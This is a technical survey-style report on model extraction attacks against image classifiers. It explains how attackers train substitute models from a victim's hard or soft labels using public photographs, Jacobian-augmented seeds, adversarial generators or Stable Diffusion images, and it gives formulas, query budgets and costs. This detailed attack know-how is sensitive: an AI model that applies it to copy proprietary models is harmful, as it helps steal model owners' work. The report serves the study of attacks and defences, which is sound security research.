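# How an attacker's data changes model extraction, and why semi-supervised learning weakens output-based defences

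## Substitute models and the data an attacker may hold

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack on a machine-learning model that its owner keeps secret but lets other people use. Many companies sell access to such models. A customer sends an input over the internet, the company's server runs the model and returns a prediction, and the customer pays for each query. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, never leave the server. But a customer who sends enough inputs and keeps the predictions can train a second model to behave much like the first. The attacker hopes to avoid most of what the owner spent on collecting data, labelling it and training the model.

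*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) traces model extraction to 2005, when Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of simple linear classifiers by querying them. Most of the research dates from 2016 or later, and much of it concerns images. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 papers that introduce ways of copying a model's behaviour, of which 47 attack image classifiers.

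Researchers use different names for the two models involved. In this report, the *victim model* is the one under attack, which papers also call the target, the oracle or the mentor. The *substitute model* is the copy, also known as a knockoff, clone, copycat or student. "Surrogate" is ambiguous because some researchers use it for the copy and others for the data that the attacker sends.

### How the attack works

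Suppose a firm sells a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. These are the classes of CIFAR-10, a public collection with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It is the field's most common test bed, and 38 of those 47 papers trained a victim model on it. The researchers train the classifier themselves, hide it behind a query interface, and then attack it as an outsider would.

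The attacker begins by collecting images, sends each one to the victim and records the answer. The images and answers together make a labelled training set, and on this the attacker trains a network of their own choosing. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions lie from the labels. For $n$ images and $K$ classes it is

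$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{i,k}\,\log \hat f(x_i)_k$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $\hat f(x_i)_k$ is the probability that the substitute gives to class $k$, and $y_{i,k}$ is the probability that the label gives to it. In ordinary training the labels come from human annotators. In extraction they come from the victim, and nothing else in the formula changes. So any advance in learning from labelled data, or in making do with fewer labels, is available to the attacker too.

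The victim can return a *hard label*, which is only the predicted class, or a *soft label*, which is the full list of class probabilities. For example, the victim might rate a blurry photograph 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. With the hard label "cat", the loss reaches zero only if the substitute puts all its probability on cat. With the soft label, the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.61 when the substitute also gives 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to dog. Soft labels therefore train the substitute to match the victim's uncertainty as well as its predicted class. Services can also return something in between, such as the top class with its score, or the few highest-scoring classes.

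The advantage of soft labels over hard ones varies a good deal. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, measured it with Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries the victim with photographs chosen without regard to its task. Against a classifier of 200 bird species, the substitute reached 54.8% accuracy with soft labels and 18.0% with hard ones. Against a classifier of 43 traffic signs, the figures were 92.4% and 91.6%. Atli and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of classes, since a single class name gives less information about the victim when there are many classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because their substitute for a ten-class CIFAR-10 model also fell, from 71.1% to 53.6%.

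Two measures of success recur throughout the literature. *Accuracy* is how often the substitute is right. *Fidelity* is how often it agrees with the victim, right or wrong. On $N$ test images with true labels $y_i$ and victim $f$, taking each model's answer as its top class,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big] \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

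where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

A substitute can be more accurate than the victim without matching all its predictions. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attacked a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.6% accuracy, using 45,000 of the victim's own training images and only the hard labels it returned. Their substitute, which had the same architecture but started from publicly available weights, reached 96.7% accuracy, three points above the victim. Its fidelity was 93.5%, and most of the disagreements were on images the victim had misclassified. The substitute matched 98% of the victim's correct predictions but only 21% of its incorrect ones.

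Whether that counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish theft from reconnaissance in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A thief wants a working classifier to use for free or to sell, and so cares about accuracy. An attacker doing reconnaissance is preparing a later attack on the victim, and might use the substitute to craft adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a model misreads them) or to work out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data. Both uses require the substitute to share the victim's mistakes, so this attacker needs fidelity. True labels in the attacker's own data therefore serve a thief at least as well as the victim's answers do, but they don't show an attacker doing reconnaissance where the victim goes wrong.

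The last quantity is the *query budget*, the number of queries an attacker can afford or send without attracting notice. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues warn against confusing the budget with the number of queries an attack needs, since a substitute may stop improving long before the budget runs out. They also compare the number of queries with the size of the victim's training set. Most published attacks use between 0.01 and 1 query per training image, which is 500 to 50,000 queries for CIFAR-10.

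Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, estimated that a commercial service would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. An attacker who needs 3,000 queries spends less than that if each query costs less than about 80 cents.

Some attacks solve for the victim's weights directly instead of training a substitute. Jagielski and colleagues built one, but it works on networks with a single hidden layer. It queries the victim with random numbers instead of photographs, so the data the attacker has collected makes no difference. That data matters a great deal in every attack that trains a substitute.

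### Four questions about the attacker's data

Papers tend to rank attackers on a single scale of data access. Atli and colleagues describe one that runs from a small subset of the victim's training set, through natural images from the same domain and natural images from elsewhere, to purely synthetic inputs. The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues sorts attacks into four types in much the same order: original data, problem-domain data (the same kind of content from a different distribution), non-problem-domain data, and no real data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker's knowledge of the training distribution on a scale from no knowledge to similar datasets from the same domain, which excludes access to the training set itself.

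Attackers can differ in at least four separate respects, and one who is better placed in one respect may be worse placed in another. A ladder leaves this out because it ranks attackers on a single scale.

Attackers differ most obviously in how many inputs they hold, which is separate from how many they send to the victim. An attacker with 50,000 photographs and money for 250 queries can have the victim label only 250, leaving 49,750 unlabelled. The basic attack cannot use the unlabelled photographs because its loss is computed only on labelled ones. Semi-supervised learning uses them by training on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones.

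An attacker's data can also vary in how closely they resemble the victim's training data. *In-distribution* data are inputs of the kind the victim was trained on, and *out-of-distribution* data are inputs unlike them. These terms are imprecise. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues note that the field lacks a clear definition of "domain", and they borrow one from research on transfer learning, in which a domain consists of a feature space and a probability distribution over it. For example, two sets of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs share a feature space but can differ in how often each kind of picture appears. The definition is sensible, but nobody can write down the distribution of "photographs of cats", so in practice researchers judge closeness by eye or by class names. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that they use the terms loosely, as the field does.

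Data can be close to the victim's domain without having been in its training set. Two photographs of the same frog, taken a second apart, are equally close to the domain, but the victim may have trained on only one of them. The 2025 review found that some authors use "original data" for anything from the same distribution, while others use it only for the exact images that the victim learned from. If a researcher splits CIFAR-10 in two, trains the victim on one half and gives the attacker the other, the attacker's half is original data under the first definition but not the second. Oliynyk and colleagues' 2023 survey reserved the phrase for data "actually used to train the target model", but their 2025 review extends it to unseen samples from the same dataset.

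Whether the attacker's images come from the victim's training set probably matters because a well-trained classifier gets nearly all of its own training images right. Its hard labels for those images mostly match the human annotators' labels, so the attacker sees few of the victim's errors, which are more common on new images. These more accurate labels would help an attacker who holds the training set, and may help explain how a substitute can become more accurate than its victim.

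An attacker's inputs may also come with true labels. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, point out that an attacker with a labelled set from the victim's own distribution could train on it instead. Shafran and colleagues agree that such an attacker often has no need to extract anything. But even an attacker with a full set of labels can learn a little from a victim that has seen far more data. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They queried it with ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and did not use ImageNet's labels in the attack. Training the larger of their two networks on the public labels gave 93.7% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right class was among the network's five best guesses. Training it on the victim's answers for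 the same images gave 94.3%. With a tenth of the images, the victim's answers improved accuracy by 1.3 points over the public labels.

Shafran and colleagues formally define an attacker as a triple: the in-distribution data the attacker can reach, the out-of-distribution data, and the policy for choosing which queries to send. This definition reduces closeness to two categories and has no separate element for membership or labels, though labels enter their argument separately.

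### Where the published attackers stand

Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced the term *data-limited* for an attacker who lacks a large set of inputs resembling the victim's training data. Such an attacker may have a million photographs, as long as few of them resemble that data. The attacker can use those few as seeds, perturbing them into synthetic queries, or can send *surrogate data*, which are real inputs from another domain. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's example, the attacker sends pictures of cats to a dog-breed classifier. Their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, gives false answers to queries that look unlike the model's training data, so it depends on the attacker being data-limited.

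Their argument contrasts the data-limited attacker with one who holds a *labelled* in-distribution set and can train without the victim's help, but it omits an attacker who has plenty of in-distribution images and no labels. This attacker still needs the victim but doesn't have to send it unusual inputs.

*How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) defines a *distribution-aware* attacker as one whose queries share semantic content with the victim's training distribution, and a *knowledge-limited* attacker as one whose queries have no such overlap. Neither definition specifies how many images the attacker has, whether they belong to the victim's training set, or whether they are labelled. The paper's distribution-aware attacker against CIFAR-10 uses 183,763 images from the ImageNet classes that match the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These are over three times as many images as the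 victim's training set contains, and they come from a different source, so "distribution-aware" does not mean that the attacker has the training data.

Atli and colleagues describe a similar attacker, who roughly knows the victim's training distribution and has a large unlabelled dataset close to it. They call this the "most capable, and yet plausible" attacker. They think it is unrealistic to assume that attackers lack such data, because they can get it from public datasets, search engines and companies that sell data.

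Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker in their learning-based attacks holds unlabelled natural data for the victim's task. They defend this as the natural assumption, since a thief presumably wants the model to label inputs they already have. Their experiments include two such attackers, who differ in whether their data includes the victim's training data. One holds ImageNet and attacks the model trained on Instagram photographs. The other attacks a CIFAR-10 classifier and holds its whole training set with the labels removed.

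There is no standard term for an attacker in this last position. "Full-data attacker" is the natural phrase, but it is less established than the other terms, and the dispute over "original data" shows how it could mislead. Here it means an attacker who holds all or nearly all of the victim's training inputs. This report specifies each time whether the attacker also has the labels, since the phrase doesn't make that clear.

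| Attacker | How many inputs | How close | From the victim's training set | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-limited (Kariyappa and Qureshi) | Few close ones, any number of others | Mostly foreign or synthetic | Not specified | Not assumed |
| Knowledge-limited (Mazeika and colleagues) | Not specified | No shared content | No | Not used |
| Distribution-aware (Mazeika and colleagues) | Not specified; 183,763 against CIFAR-10 | Shared content | Not required | Not used |
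| "Most capable, and yet plausible" (Atli and colleagues) | Large | Close | Not required | None |
| ImageNet thief (Jagielski and colleagues) | 1.3 million, or a tenth of that | Same task | Not assumed | Set aside |
| CIFAR-10 thief (Jagielski and colleagues) | 50,000 | Identical | All | Removed |
| Full-data attacker | All or nearly all | Identical | All or nearly all | Stated each time |

### Hard cases

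The first case is an attacker who has every image that the ten-class victim learned from but none of the labels. By Kariyappa and Qureshi's wording, this attacker isn't data-limited. They expect a well-supplied attacker to train a model alone, but this one can't without labels. The case is plausible because a firm might build such a classifier by gathering photographs from the open web and paying people to label them, and anyone else can gather much the same photographs. Shafran and colleagues treat collecting CIFAR-10's images as practically free, so the labels this attacker lacks are the whole expense in their figures. Retinal scans from a hospital would be quite different, because the images themselves are hard to obtain.

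Even a complete training set does not yield a perfect copy. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Their attacker had the victim's exact training set and answers, and knew the training setup. The substitutes agreed with the victim on 93.4% of test images. Giving the attacker the same random starting weights and the same ordering of the data raised agreement only to 93.7%, because tiny variations in how graphics chips do arithmetic were enough to change the course of training. Both figures exceed the victim's accuracy of about 90%, which counts against the claim in *Attackers Can Do Better* that a victim's accuracy caps the fidelity of its copies. The cap seems to be a strong tendency rather than a strict limit, and it arises because substitutes learn the victim's mistakes poorly.

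The attack is harder when the attacker has only new images of the same kind. These might come from the same source as the victim's data, as when a researcher splits a dataset in half. They might instead show the same ten classes but come from a different source, which weakens the attack. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measured this effect by changing the source of the images while keeping the victim, the substitute's design and the number of queries the same. They requested only hard labels. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself; from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes; or from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, which they used to make images of those classes. Against the victim with 93.6% accuracy, their substitutes scored as follows.

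| Source of the queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own training images | 82.3% | 89.1% | 95.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.3% | 82.2% | 89.4% |
| Generated images | 66.1% | 69.4% | 77.1% |

Five thousand of the victim's own training images did about as well as 45,000 from CINIC-10, so an attacker with images from another source can get about the same result but needs roughly nine times as many queries. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gap arises because the CIFAR-10 images were similar to the training data and how much because they were included in it, since they were both. Querying with a half of CIFAR-10 held out of the victim's training would have separated the two effects. CINIC-10 combines images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so an attacker who uses it without filtering may hold some of the victim's training images. If that happened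 here, the true penalty for using images from another source is larger than the table suggests.

CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10, with images of the same size in 100 other classes. Kariyappa and Qureshi use it as surrogate data against a CIFAR-10 model and treat it as out-of-distribution. They have some evidence for this, because the victim's highest class probability tends to be lower on CIFAR-100 images than on CIFAR-10 test images. Mazeika and colleagues also count the two datasets as disjoint, which by definition makes their attacker with CIFAR-100 images knowledge-limited.

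Yet the knowledge-limited attacker did almost as well as the distribution-aware one against the CIFAR-10 victim. With no defence in place, the victim had 94.0% accuracy, the distribution-aware substitute 91.0% and the knowledge-limited substitute 89.8%. The gap was much wider when the attacker used CIFAR-10 images to query a CIFAR-100 victim with 75.0% accuracy: the distribution-aware substitute reached 64.5% and the knowledge-limited one 55.5%. Images from ten classes seem to be a worse base for learning a hundred classes than the other way round. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that distribution-aware attacks are far more effective, which overstates their result for the CIFAR-10 victim. In both comparisons the distribution-aware attacker also had at least two and a half times as many images, since each CIFAR collection has only 60,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having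 more images from the effect of having images closer to the victim's training data.

CIFAR-100's class names and the victim's confidence on its images both mark it as foreign to CIFAR-10, yet it is nearly as useful to an attacker as CIFAR-10 itself. Class names are also an unreliable way to judge whether datasets overlap. Atli and colleagues report that CIFAR-10's labels do not overlap with ImageNet's, although they later concede that the two share families of classes. Mazeika and colleagues found enough overlap between the same two datasets to build a query set of more than 180,000 images. ImageNet labels dogs by breed, for example, so it contains images of dogs even though "dog" is not one of its labels. The victim's confidence is the relevant test for a defence that has to spot foreign queries, but it is a weak guide to how much an attacker can steal.

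The most troublesome attacker has no images but does have a public *pretrained* network, one that somebody else has already trained on a large general collection such as ImageNet. None of the four questions covers this case. Under Kariyappa and Qureshi's definition, which counts inputs, this attacker is as data-limited as anyone can be. But the network's weights already encode much of what can be learned from its training images, such as how to tell fur from metal. The 2025 review lists pretrained models as a separate kind of attacker knowledge that earlier work had overlooked. It also found that 29 of the 47 papers never make clear whether their substitutes started from pretrained weights, so readers of those papers can't tell how much help the attacker had.

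Pretraining can help an attacker a lot. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a small network trained from scratch on 1,000 of the victim's images reached 50.4% accuracy, while a pretrained network reached 82.3% from the same images. Part of that difference arose because the two networks were of different types. With 45,000 images, the gap narrowed to about five points, as one would expect if pretraining stands in for data the attacker doesn't have.

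Image generators also make it harder to classify attacks by the data they use. An attacker who asks Stable Diffusion for ten classes of pictures has collected no photographs, and many authors would call the attack "data-free", but the generator was trained on an enormous number of photographs. The 2025 review found that "data-free" is used to mean either that no real data enters the attack at any stage or only that the substitute never trains on any. It classifies attacks by the second meaning, while acknowledging that those with public generators use outside data implicitly. The safest course is to use "data-limited" only to describe inputs and to report pretraining and generators alongside it.

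An attacker in this position also has trouble telling how well the extraction has worked. Substitutes trained on 45,000 generated images scored 95% on other generated images, the only test the attacker could run, but 77% on real ones.

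## Attackers with no data from the victim's domain

An attacker who has no images like the victim's training data must query the victim with something else, and random noise doesn't work. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) sent 100,000 noise images to a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a substitute on its answers. The substitute agreed with the victim on 10.6% of test images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. Using 120,000 public photographs instead raised agreement to 85.0%. They say noise failed because the victim rarely assigned it to many of its classes, so the substitute could not learn those classes.

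Researchers have found better queries in photographs from other domains, altered copies of a few genuine examples, and images produced by generators. Altering genuine examples requires the attacker to already have a few images from the victim's domain.

### Photographs of other things

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) showed that an attacker can use ordinary photographs to extract a model. The paper assumes that the attacker does not know the victim's training data, its architecture, or what its output classes mean. The attacker draws photographs at random from a large public collection such as ImageNet, collects the victim's soft labels for them, and uses these to train a network initialised with weights pretrained on ImageNet.

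"Knockoff Nets" attacked four classifiers, which recognised 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 indoor scenes and five grades of diabetic eye disease. With 60,000 ImageNet images as queries, the substitutes reached between 82% and 96% of their victims' accuracy. The bird substitute scored 68.0%, against the victim's 76.5%. Querying with the victim's own training set of about 6,000 photographs gave 70.3%. Sending ten times as many queries therefore made up for most of the attacker's lack of bird photographs.

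Pictures of furniture can teach a network to tell birds apart. One explanation is that a classifier has to spread its probability over its classes whatever picture it receives. It might give a striped cushion 6% for a species with barred wings and 1% for a plain one, and over thousands of pictures these probabilities probably reveal which colours and textures the victim associates with which species. Another explanation is that ImageNet contains a lot of birds. Only 1% of the victim's class names appear in ImageNet, but when Orekondy and colleagues let an algorithm choose which categories to query, it chose mostly birds and other animals.

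That algorithm uses reinforcement learning. It keeps a score for each ImageNet category, raising the score when photographs from that category produce rewards above the recent average and lowering it when the rewards are below average. The reward is higher when the victim is confident, when its answers cover many classes, and when the substitute's prediction differs from the victim's. Compared with choosing ImageNet photographs at random, the algorithm raised the substitute's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points on objects, birds and scenes. It lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on eye disease, where the victim was confident about every image and the reward gave little guidance.

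ActiveThief also chooses its queries, but its public photographs don't need category labels. The attacker uses a tenth of the query budget on randomly chosen photographs and trains a first substitute on the victim's outputs. The substitute then predicts labels for all the remaining photographs, which requires no queries, and a selection rule uses those predictions to choose the next batch. The attacker retrains the substitute from scratch after each batch and repeats the cycle, typically ten times.

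Pal and colleagues compared several selection rules. The uncertainty rule takes the photographs for which the substitute's prediction is least certain, as measured by its entropy, $-\sum_k \hat f(x)_k \log \hat f(x)_k$. K-center keeps the batch varied by taking photographs whose predictions are farthest from the predictions for photographs already in the labelled set. Another rule uses DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that flips a model's prediction. This rule takes the photographs that need the least change, which are those close to a boundary between two classes.

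The gains over random choice were small. With 10,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 victim and only hard labels in return, random choice gave 63.8% agreement, the best rule 64.2%, and DeepFool combined with K-center 61.5%. With 30,000 queries the same combination reached 78.4%, against 76.8% for random choice. The best rule helped more on traffic signs, where it beat random choice by five points at 10,000 queries. Most of the attack's success seems to come from using real, varied photographs rather than from choosing among them.

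Atli and colleagues repeated the Knockoff Nets attack on three of its four tasks and added traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Their attacker sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to each victim. The last two columns of the table give the full results of their separate comparison of soft and hard labels.

| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Substitute, main experiment | Substitute, soft labels | Substitute, hard labels |
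|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds (CUBS) | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Eye disease (Diabetic5) | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The main experiment also used soft labels, but its results differ from the soft-label column by up to 17 points, and the paper doesn't explain why. The last two columns can still be usefully compared with each other, but their absolute figures are less reliable.

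The main results confirm that the attack works, but the photographs have to be varied. When Atli and colleagues sent retinal scans to the other four victims, the substitutes scored between 3.9% and 41.9%. In addition, all five victims in the table and their substitutes started from public ImageNet weights. The substitute reached only 54.5% accuracy against a five-layer traffic-sign classifier that was trained from scratch and scored 91.5%, and 61.4% against a nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 84.5%.

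The experiment doesn't show that training from scratch protects a model, because those two victims also had much smaller and different architectures. Oliynyk and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 victims with the same architecture in *Attackers Can Do Better*, one pretrained and the other trained from scratch. Using 45,000 CINIC-10 images from the same ten classes, a pretrained substitute reached 91.4% accuracy against the pretrained victim and 89.4% against the other. This two-point difference is small, and less than the difference between the victims' own accuracies.

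### Why these attackers depend on soft labels

The cross-entropy loss shows what a hard label leaves out. Let $z_k$ be the substitute's raw score for class $k$, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. For a single image, the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat f(x)_k - y_k$$

so training pushes each class's probability towards the value in the label. Suppose the bird classifier receives a photograph of a teapot and gives 4% to one finch, 3% to a sparrow and 0.1% to an albatross. The soft label pushes the substitute towards those values and towards 197 others. The hard label pushes the finch towards 100% and everything else towards zero, which wipes out the difference between sparrow and albatross and turns a very weak preference for the finch into certainty. Pal and colleagues explain the advantage of probabilities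 in much the same way: every query trains every output of the substitute.

This matters less when the attacker's photographs show the victim's classes, because the victim tends to put nearly all its probability on one class and the hard label loses little information. It matters most when the photographs come from outside the victim's domain and there are many classes. If the victim had divided 100,000 answers evenly, each bird species would have been the top class 500 times and each traffic sign about 2,300 times. But the victim's answers to such photographs are not spread evenly. Even with CIFAR-10's ten classes, the victim labelled relatively few of the ImageNet photographs "horse", and the substitute recognised 79% of horses, compared with the victim's 96%.

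More queries can make up for some of the detail that hard labels leave out. On traffic signs, Pal and colleagues' substitute reached 86.9% agreement from 10,000 soft labels and 72.7% from 10,000 hard ones, while Atli and colleagues found almost no difference between the two with 100,000 queries. The setups differ, but the results are consistent if hard labels mainly increase the number of queries an attack needs. That wouldn't explain the fall on CIFAR-10, which the number of classes couldn't explain either, because that attacker already had an average of 10,000 answers per class.

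Newer results also suggest that the gap widens with the number of classes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, trained substitutes on generated images. Hard labels lowered the substitutes' accuracy by 7 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on CIFAR-100, and 13 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They sent more queries per class in the two larger tasks, so a shortage of queries doesn't explain the wider gaps.

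### Altered copies of a few real images

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues took a different approach in 2017. Their attacker has a small set of in-distribution images, the seeds, and makes new queries by altering them. The method, *Jacobian-based augmentation*, takes its name from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each of a network's outputs with respect to each of its inputs. If $S_t$ is the attacker's set of images after $t$ rounds, the next set is

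$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \hat f(x)_{c(x)}\big) \;:\; x \in S_t \,\big\}$$

where $c(x)$ is the hard label that the victim gave to $x$, $\nabla_x \hat f(x)_{c(x)}$ is the row of the substitute's Jacobian for that class, and $\lambda$ is a small step size.

Suppose the attacker has 100 seeds, ten for each CIFAR-10 class. The attacker sends them all to the victim and trains a first substitute on the answers. Suppose also that one seed the victim labelled "cat" has only three pixels, with values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90. The attacker computes how the substitute's probability for "cat" changes as each pixel brightens, and gets 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3. The attacker uses only the signs of these numbers, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the first and third pixels go up by 0.1 and the second goes down by 0.1. The new image is 0.30, 0.40, 1.00.

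The substitute scores the new image as more cat-like than the old one. The attacker sends the image to the victim for a label. If the label is "dog", the substitute was wrong about that direction, and training on the new label corrects it. Doing the same for every seed takes another 100 queries and gives the attacker 200 labelled images for retraining the substitute. The set doubles each round, so after six rounds it holds 6,400 images.

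All 6,400 images derive from the same 100 pictures, and small alterations won't produce a breed of cat that those pictures don't show. Orekondy and colleagues describe the victims of such attacks as shallow networks. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that the resulting copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks, and points out that accuracy was not the aim. Papernot and colleagues wanted a substitute model for crafting adversarial examples.

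Public photographs served that purpose at least as well. Pal and colleagues made adversarial examples on both kinds of substitute. On CIFAR-10, the victim misclassified 82.6% of the examples made using Papernot and colleagues' method and between 84% and 86% of those made using public photographs. On traffic signs, the figures were 84.8% and about 93%. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues tried a related method that used DeepFool to alter generated images. Compared with sending unaltered images, it reduced the substitute's accuracy in ten of fifteen tests and never improved it by more than about three percentage points.

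### Generators trained against the victim

Data-free extraction, in its original form, uses no photographs at all. The attacker trains two networks together: the substitute and a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into images. If $D(x)$ measures the distance between the victim's and the substitute's probabilities for image $x$, the two networks pull in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\hat f}\;\max_{G}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,D(G(z))\,\big]$$

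The generator learns to make images on which the victim and the substitute disagree, and the substitute learns to agree with the victim on them. These images don't have to look like anything recognizable. Each time the substitute learns to match the victim on them, the generator has to find new disagreements.

The difficulty is that the generator can improve only if the attacker knows how $D$ changes when the image changes, and that depends on the victim's hidden weights. MAZE, one of the early attacks of this kind, estimates the change by trial, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts. A standard estimate of this type is

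$$\nabla_x D(x) \approx \frac{d}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{D(x+\epsilon u_i)-D(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, the $u_i$ are $m$ random directions of length one, and $\epsilon$ is tiny. The attacker nudges the image in each direction, queries the victim again and sees how much the disagreement changed.

Estimating gradients for the generator takes many queries. With ten directions, each image needs eleven queries, so a batch of 256 images needs 2,816 for one adjustment to the generator. A budget of 20 million queries allows about 7,100 adjustments, which is not many for a network that begins by producing noise. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that such attacks need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a typical 2023 price of about $0.001 a query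 for the first million, with discounts after that, so 20 million queries would cost up to $20,000. That is about eight times what Shafran and colleagues estimated it would cost to have people label all of CIFAR-10.

Extraction is harder with hard labels, because a tiny change to an image almost never changes the victim's top class, so the attacker usually learns nothing about which direction to move in. Later methods work around this, for example by rewarding the generator for images that cover all the classes, but they still lose accuracy. In published CIFAR-10 results collected by Oliynyk and colleagues, substitutes reached 85% to 94% accuracy with soft labels and 8 to 30 million queries. Dual Student Networks, a 2023 method by Beetham and colleagues, reached 91.3% with 20 million soft labels and 78.7% with 20 million hard ones.

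### Public generators and small query budgets

*Attackers Can Do Better* argues that attackers never needed the millions of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 victims and attacked each with 180 substitutes, one for every combination of three substitute architectures, three image sources, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing queries. Every victim returned only hard labels. The researchers generated images for the attacker without data by prompting Stable Diffusion with class names or, for birds, with a list of families such as owls, ducks and parrots.

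Against the victim with 93.6% accuracy, a pretrained substitute reached 73.7% accuracy using 10,000 randomly chosen generated images. Choosing the 10,000 with ActiveThief's combination of DeepFool and K-center raised that to 78.5%, almost exactly the accuracy Dual Student Networks achieved with 2,000 times as many queries. The selection rule helped less reliably with fewer queries, and against another victim it did slightly worse than random choice at 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that, with so few queries, the first substitute had seen too few images to rank the rest.

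Oliynyk and colleagues' attacker used far fewer queries than the older hard-label attacks but did not match the best of them, which reached 84.5% and 87.9% with 8 million queries. Doubling its budget to 20,000 queries gained less than half a percentage point, which did not close the gap.

Their attacker also had the advantages of knowing the class names, which the Knockoff Nets attacker did not, and of having both a public generator and a pretrained network. A smaller substitute without pretraining reached only 43.0% from 10,000 randomly chosen generated images, 31 points below the pretrained one. Part of that gap may again come from the difference in architecture.

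Shi and colleagues trained a substitute that scored 80.6% on CIFAR-10 without querying the victim, so it is unclear how much an attacker with no data from the victim's domain takes from the victim. They trained it on 200,000 images generated with Stable Diffusion, each labelled with the class name in its prompt. It was more accurate than Oliynyk and colleagues' substitute was after 10,000 queries. Adding 5,000 hard labels from the victim raised its accuracy to 81.5%, though the paper also gives 87% for the same budget, which contradicts its table. With 200,000 hard labels it reached 87.9%, compared with 93.9% for the victim. MAZE and four similar attacks scored between 10% and 13% with 5,000 queries.

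The first 5,000 answers probably added little because most hard labels matched the class the attacker had already put in the prompt. When Oliynyk and colleagues gave their victim generated images, its label matched the prompted class 91% of the time. Soft labels helped far more. With 5,000 of them, Shi and colleagues' substitute reached 88.8%, slightly better than with 200,000 hard labels. The victim's answers also helped more on CIFAR-100, where the substitute rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.5% with 150,000 hard labels.

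It matters little to a thief whether the substitute's knowledge came from the victim or from Stable Diffusion. It does matter to an attacker using the substitute for reconnaissance, who needs it to reproduce the victim's mistakes, and accuracy figures don't show whether it does.

A more recent attack, *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026), doesn't need class names. It searches the internal space from which Stable Diffusion builds its images for pictures that make the victim spread its probability across classes, then queries the victim with clusters of similar pictures. The paper reports 41.5% agreement with a CIFAR-10 victim after 2,000 hard-label queries and 68.9% after 10,000. These figures deserve caution because the search maximises the entropy of the victim's probabilities, which hard labels don't provide, and the paper doesn't explain how the search works without them. The paper also reports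 62.3% for DFME, an older data-free attack, at 10,000 hard-label queries, whereas Shi and colleagues found that DFME did no better than guessing with 5,000.

The low-query attacks by Oliynyk, Shi, Thesia and their colleagues all target everyday subjects that a public generator can produce, such as animals, vehicles, house numbers and road signs. None targets medical images. Knockoff Nets copied the eye-disease classifier less well than any other victim in the original experiments, and again in Atli and colleagues' main experiment, where the substitute reached only three quarters of the classifier's accuracy.

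## What a growing share of the training data buys

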